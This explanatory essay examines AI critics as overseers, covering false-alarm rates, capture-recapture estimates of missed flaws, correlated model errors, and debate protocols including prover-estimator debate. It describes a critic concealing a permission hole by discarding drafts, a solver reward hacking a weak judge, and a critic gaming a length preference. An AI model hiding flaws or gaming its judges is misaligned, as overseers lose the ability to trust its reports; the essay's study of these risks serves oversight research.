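Measurements of how often critics raise false alarms vary widely. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), researchers asked six models to review statistical claims for problems, and all six criticised every valid claim. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, one system invented about 3.6% of the flaws it raised and another invented 16.2%, but none of the invented flaws was critical. If that holds more widely, an overseer could save effort by checking only the alleged flaws that would be critical if real.

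The method fails completely if the critic never names the flaw. A critic trying to hide a permission hole has no reason to leave even a 1% chance of mentioning it. If it can write private drafts, it can discard any that mention the hole, so overseers have a reason to insist on reading the drafts. A critic can also never name a flaw that it isn't trying to hide, just as Gekhman and colleagues' models never produced some answers in 1,000 attempts.

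Three hundred critiques that don't mention permissions suggest that this critic names a permissions hole less than about 1% of the time, but they can't show whether there is one.

### Comparing several critics

A company can also ask a different critic and use the overlap between the two lists of flaws to estimate how many flaws both critics missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they might mark and release some fish, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Software researchers adopted the method in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson, Thelin and colleagues, 2004).

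Suppose two critics review the whole payroll system. One finds 20 real flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second critic found 10 of the first critic's 20 flaws, so it seems to find about half of all flaws. Its 15 flaws should then be about half the total, so the total is about 30. Together the critics found 25 different flaws (20 + 15 − 10), so about 5 remain unfound.

Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998), in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*, give the general derivation. If there are *N* flaws and the critics independently find each one with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, the expected lengths of their lists are *Np*₁ and *Np*₂, and the expected number of shared flaws is *Np*₁*p*₂. Writing *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the actual lengths and *m* for the number shared, the estimate is

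*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂ / *m* = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The formula uses only the confirmed flaws on each list, so it doesn't require knowing the critics' reasons. But it assumes that one critic's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other critic found it. Suppose the payroll system also has 20 permission holes that neither critic names. The lists stay the same, so the formula still implies that 5 flaws remain, when the true number is 25.

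The estimate can be badly wrong even without a complete blind spot. Suppose there are 25 obvious flaws that each critic has an 80% chance of finding, and 100 subtle ones that each has a 10% chance of finding. Each critic will typically find 20 obvious flaws and 10 subtle ones, with 17 flaws on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 30 × 30 / 17, or about 53, when there are 125. Together the critics have found 43, so the company would expect about 10 more when 82 remain.

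Versions of the method that allow for differences in difficulty help, but Briand and colleagues warn that even these occasionally give extreme over- or underestimates. *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, by Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, found that software inspections don't fully satisfy the method's assumptions, so it underestimates the number of remaining faults. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors.

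Those studies concerned human inspectors. AI models may share more blind spots, judging by how often they make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. Across pairs drawn from 71 models, their wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if each model had picked a wrong option at random. Some agreement is expected because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models came from the same company.

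More recent studies have also found strong correlations. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Human forecasters' errors usually correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

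AI critiques also resemble one another. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. When they paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers, 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same point, compared with 3% of the pairs from two people. Part of the difference arises because each AI reviewer made about four criticisms and each person about nine, so each match made up a larger share of the AI pairs.

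Reviews of the same paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR have become more alike. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measured overlap as the number of problems that two reviews share, divided by the number in the review that raises fewer. Overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for the 2027 one, and a third reviewer added fewer new problems (5.46, down from 6.12). Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more, but overlap also rose among the other reviews, though the detector may have missed AI use in some of them.

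Reviewers' findings may overlap because the reviewers share a blind spot or because good reviewers agree about obvious flaws, but capture-recapture treats all overlap as a sign of thoroughness. If the two payroll critics had both named 14 of the same flaws instead of 10, the estimated total would fall to 20 × 15 / 14, or about 21. They would have named 21 flaws between them, so the company would conclude that almost nothing remained.

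Extra critics can be worth having even if the estimate of what they missed is unreliable. In the Colombian law study, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, though some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives. A company that checks every cited flaw avoids this, because a developer can confirm the permission hole even if only one critic in fifteen names it.

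Using both people and models also helps. About a quarter of the AI criticisms in the study of *Nature*-family papers matched nothing the human reviewers had said, and experts judged 82% of those to be correct. But three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms that the human reviewers made, so replacing the human reviewers with them would have lost the rest.

### Setting critics against each other

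Adding critics doesn't give any of them a reason to mention what the others leave out, but debate does. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems to argue with each other in short statements, with a person then judging which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose one model defends the payroll patch and admits only the date error. Its opponent earns a reward if the judge rejects the patch, so it has an incentive to point out the permission hole. The judge confirms the hole by testing it from an ordinary employee's account, and rejects the patch without needing to know the opponent's real reason for disliking it.

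The debaters can also narrow a difficult dispute to something a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a critic that says a function returns the wrong value. The coding model defends the function step by step, until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company's live system uses. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest of the code.

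In 1986 the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied a similar arrangement, in which a decision-maker relies on verifiable information from people with a stake in the decision. With one interested party, the decision-maker has to be suspicious and know what that party wants. Competition between well-informed parties with sufficiently opposed interests can reduce or remove this need, because one side has a reason to disclose what the other omits.

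This works only if the opponent knows about the flaw, and two copies of one model may both overlook the permission hole. An opponent that can win with the date error alone also has no reason to mention permissions. The company would need to correct the date and hold another debate, in which the opponent would have to find a new objection.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges more than consultancy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge. That same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues also compared the two on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller benefits. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the advantage in the hidden-passage experiments came from showing judges evidence they lacked,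 rather than from helping them check it. In some of these comparisons, researchers also assigned the adviser a wrong answer half the time, which could make consultancy look worse than it would if advisers chose their own answers.

The newer study removed both differences. The judge saw the whole problem, the adviser defended its own answer, and the critic could agree or disagree with that answer. Debate beat consultancy in three of the five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers, though one judge improved mainly by accepting more right ones.

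Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check rather than take on trust. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. A single independent critique gave most of the benefit, which suggests that the back-and-forth matters less than having someone check a critic's claims. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, and the tasks were all coding and logic problems with definite answers.

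Experiments with people have had encouraging but modest results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy hardly changed (51.3% to 48.8%). However, the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final score was not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

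Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall could have been due to chance.

The incentive to name omissions should matter most during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, while a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. Without a critic, the solver learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for much longer. A model trained with known correct answers reached 77.3%.

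But the critic could also exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. The researchers prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They acknowledge that the limit can keep the critic from explaining itself fully. In a review of the payroll system, it could also force the critic to leave out real flaws.

### Flaws that neither side can locate

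Debate can also fail when the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but can't say where. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the problem of obfuscated arguments, and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number used as a challenge in cryptography. Standard tests show that it isn't prime. Suppose a dishonest debater nevertheless argues that it has no prime factors, by choosing a number *X* and making two claims:

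- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than *X*.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false, but can't reliably say which unless they can factor the number. The dishonest debater can say that the honest debater's proof must also contain a mistake somewhere. The judge sees two long arguments, and each debater insists that the other's is wrong but can't point to the error.

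Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. But when they ran debates between people, a dishonest debater could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The honest debater in these cases has a discrimination-critique gap, meaning it can tell that an argument is flawed but can't find the flaw, so rewarding it for naming flaws doesn't help.

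Requiring faithful arguments wouldn't solve the problem either. Barnes and Christiano considered identifying obfuscated arguments by whether they differ from how the debater reached its conclusion. But an honest expert who recognises an answer from experience may also have to construct a different argument that an outsider can follow.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded by changing what the opponent has to do. In their prover-estimator debate, Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator:

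1. Alice breaks her main claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. Alice picks one of the claims and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

Bob can therefore express suspicion without naming a flaw. Suppose Alice argues that the payroll patch is safe because of 20 claims, all of which must be true. Bob suspects a mistake but can't find it, so he gives each claim a 95% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Alice can win only by identifying a wrong estimate. If she doesn't know where the mistake is either, she can't expect to gain by challenging any estimate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can produce good enough estimates with computing effort comparable to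 Alice's.

But Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. If all 20 claims are true, each of his estimates is only 5 points too low, so challenging any one of them gains her little. The protocol's guarantee that an honest Alice can win therefore holds only if she has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. The researchers changed the definition of stability to correct an error in an earlier version of the main theorem.

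If Alice can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects her claim even when it is true. This protects against hidden flaws, but it could also lead to a sound payroll patch being rejected, because a single missing permission check would make the patch unsafe. To defend the patch, Alice would need enough overlapping evidence about who can open the export that doubts about one test wouldn't change the conclusion.
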